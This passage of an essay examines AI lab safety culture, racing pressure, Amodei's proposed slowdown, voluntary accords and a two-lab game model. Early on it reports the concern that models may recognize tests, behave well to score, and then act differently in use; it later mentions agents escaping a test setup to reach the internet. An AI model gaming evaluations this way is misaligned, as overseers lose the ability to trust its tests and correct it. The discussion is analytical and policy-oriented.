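Robinson's second concern is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he thinks the latest models may recognize a test, behave well to get a good score, and then act quite differently in use. An airline's checklist works because engineers know what a sound engine looks like and an engine can't change its behavior because it is being inspected. If a model can, staff could follow an excellent procedure exactly and still record the wrong answer.

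Navaie makes the same point about tests and adds that no finite set of them can cover everything a general-purpose model may encounter. He also found signs that alignment researchers seldom check one another's results. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. He coded the papers alone, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, a lab that relies on this research relies on results that few outsiders have verified.

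Robinson says that "AI companies don't know how" to take the care he wants, "but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). This is true of backups, planning and network settings, which labs could learn from people who run reactors and airports, but not of alignment, for which Robinson himself asks for new science.

A lab can be generative while a science problem remains unsolved, since its staff could still look for signs of misalignment, report them freely and halt the work when they couldn't explain what they saw. But it might have to stop building more capable models until the problem was solved. The argument from racing is hardest to answer here, because a lab can absorb a delay of a few hours to check a network, and perhaps a few weeks to fix a model, but would lose its place at the frontier if it waited several years and its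 rivals didn't.

### Attempts to relax the race

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, is the most prominent attempt to arrange such a wait. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems so that researchers could understand the threats better. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. They may notice when a lab breaks a promise, but they don't stop a lab that waits from losing customers to its competitors. Coordination would prevent losses to the labs that had also agreed to slow down.

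Altman wrote that he agreed about the need to pace frontier development. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In effect, he was arguing that a responsible company can wait on its own. Meta's delay supports that argument for short waits, but it is little evidence of whether a lab could sustain a wait of years. His reply also shows how fragile a voluntary slowdown would be, because if Meta carried on while the others waited, it would be in the position of the lab that gets 64 points.

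Talks on common standards had begun before the essay. Hassabis had proposed his testing body in July, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. A standards body would give the labs common tests, so a company could no longer gain time by choosing easier ones. The effect would depend on whether a lab could refuse to join. Hassabis modeled his proposal on a body that American brokerage firms generally have to join and that can fine or expel them.

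Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation between competitors. Airlines do help one another on safety, but they must also follow binding rules, which the labs mostly lack. He also said the three companies needed no antitrust exemption to coordinate on safety. That is more plausible for shared tests than for an agreement on release dates, which a court might see as competitors restricting supply.

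Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. According to Claims Journal, the bill covers information sharing but not agreements to slow down. It would help labs learn from each other's near misses, as OpenAI might have done before the Hugging Face attack.

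Binding rules would have to come from a government. The petition that Wang signed would take the decision about pace away from any single company. OpenAI said in September that it favored a federal AI governance framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and was open to a Senate proposal on catastrophic risks. Claims Journal wrote at the time that any proposal was unlikely to pass before the end of the year. President Trump had just dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax".

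Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, in which the companies promised to "self-police", in Tom's Hardware's words. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. Controls, auditors and committees are typical of the calculative rung. They could improve a lab that has few of them, such as xAI, but they do not protect a lab that waits from falling behind its competitors.

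The two-lab game suggests why a promise to slow down would need more than goodwill. If both labs promise to wait, and each threatens to return to racing for good if the other breaks its word, a lab that breaks the promise gains 19 points immediately. It then loses one point in each later round, getting 44 instead of 45. Breaking the promise therefore leaves a lab better off unless the labs expect to compete for about twenty more rounds. The threat of a renewed race is weak because the labs do almost as well racing as waiting, while outsiders bear most of the harm.

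The United States may still adopt stronger minimum requirements. Globes reports that a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should be responsible for, so its advice would be due around the beginning of February 2027. The administration also wants the country to keep its technological lead, and an American rule would not bind Chinese labs.

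The early history of nuclear weapons is a discouraging precedent for the global part of Amodei's plan. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear technology under an international organization. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. A pause that began while American labs were ahead could look much the same to the Chinese government. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only when each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in limiting it.

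Cooperation on safety may be possible sooner. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which Hatz also reviews, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Letting a rival test an unreleased model would take that kind of trust, but warning it that a certain test setup had let agents reach the internet would take much less, and a lab could do that without slowing down.
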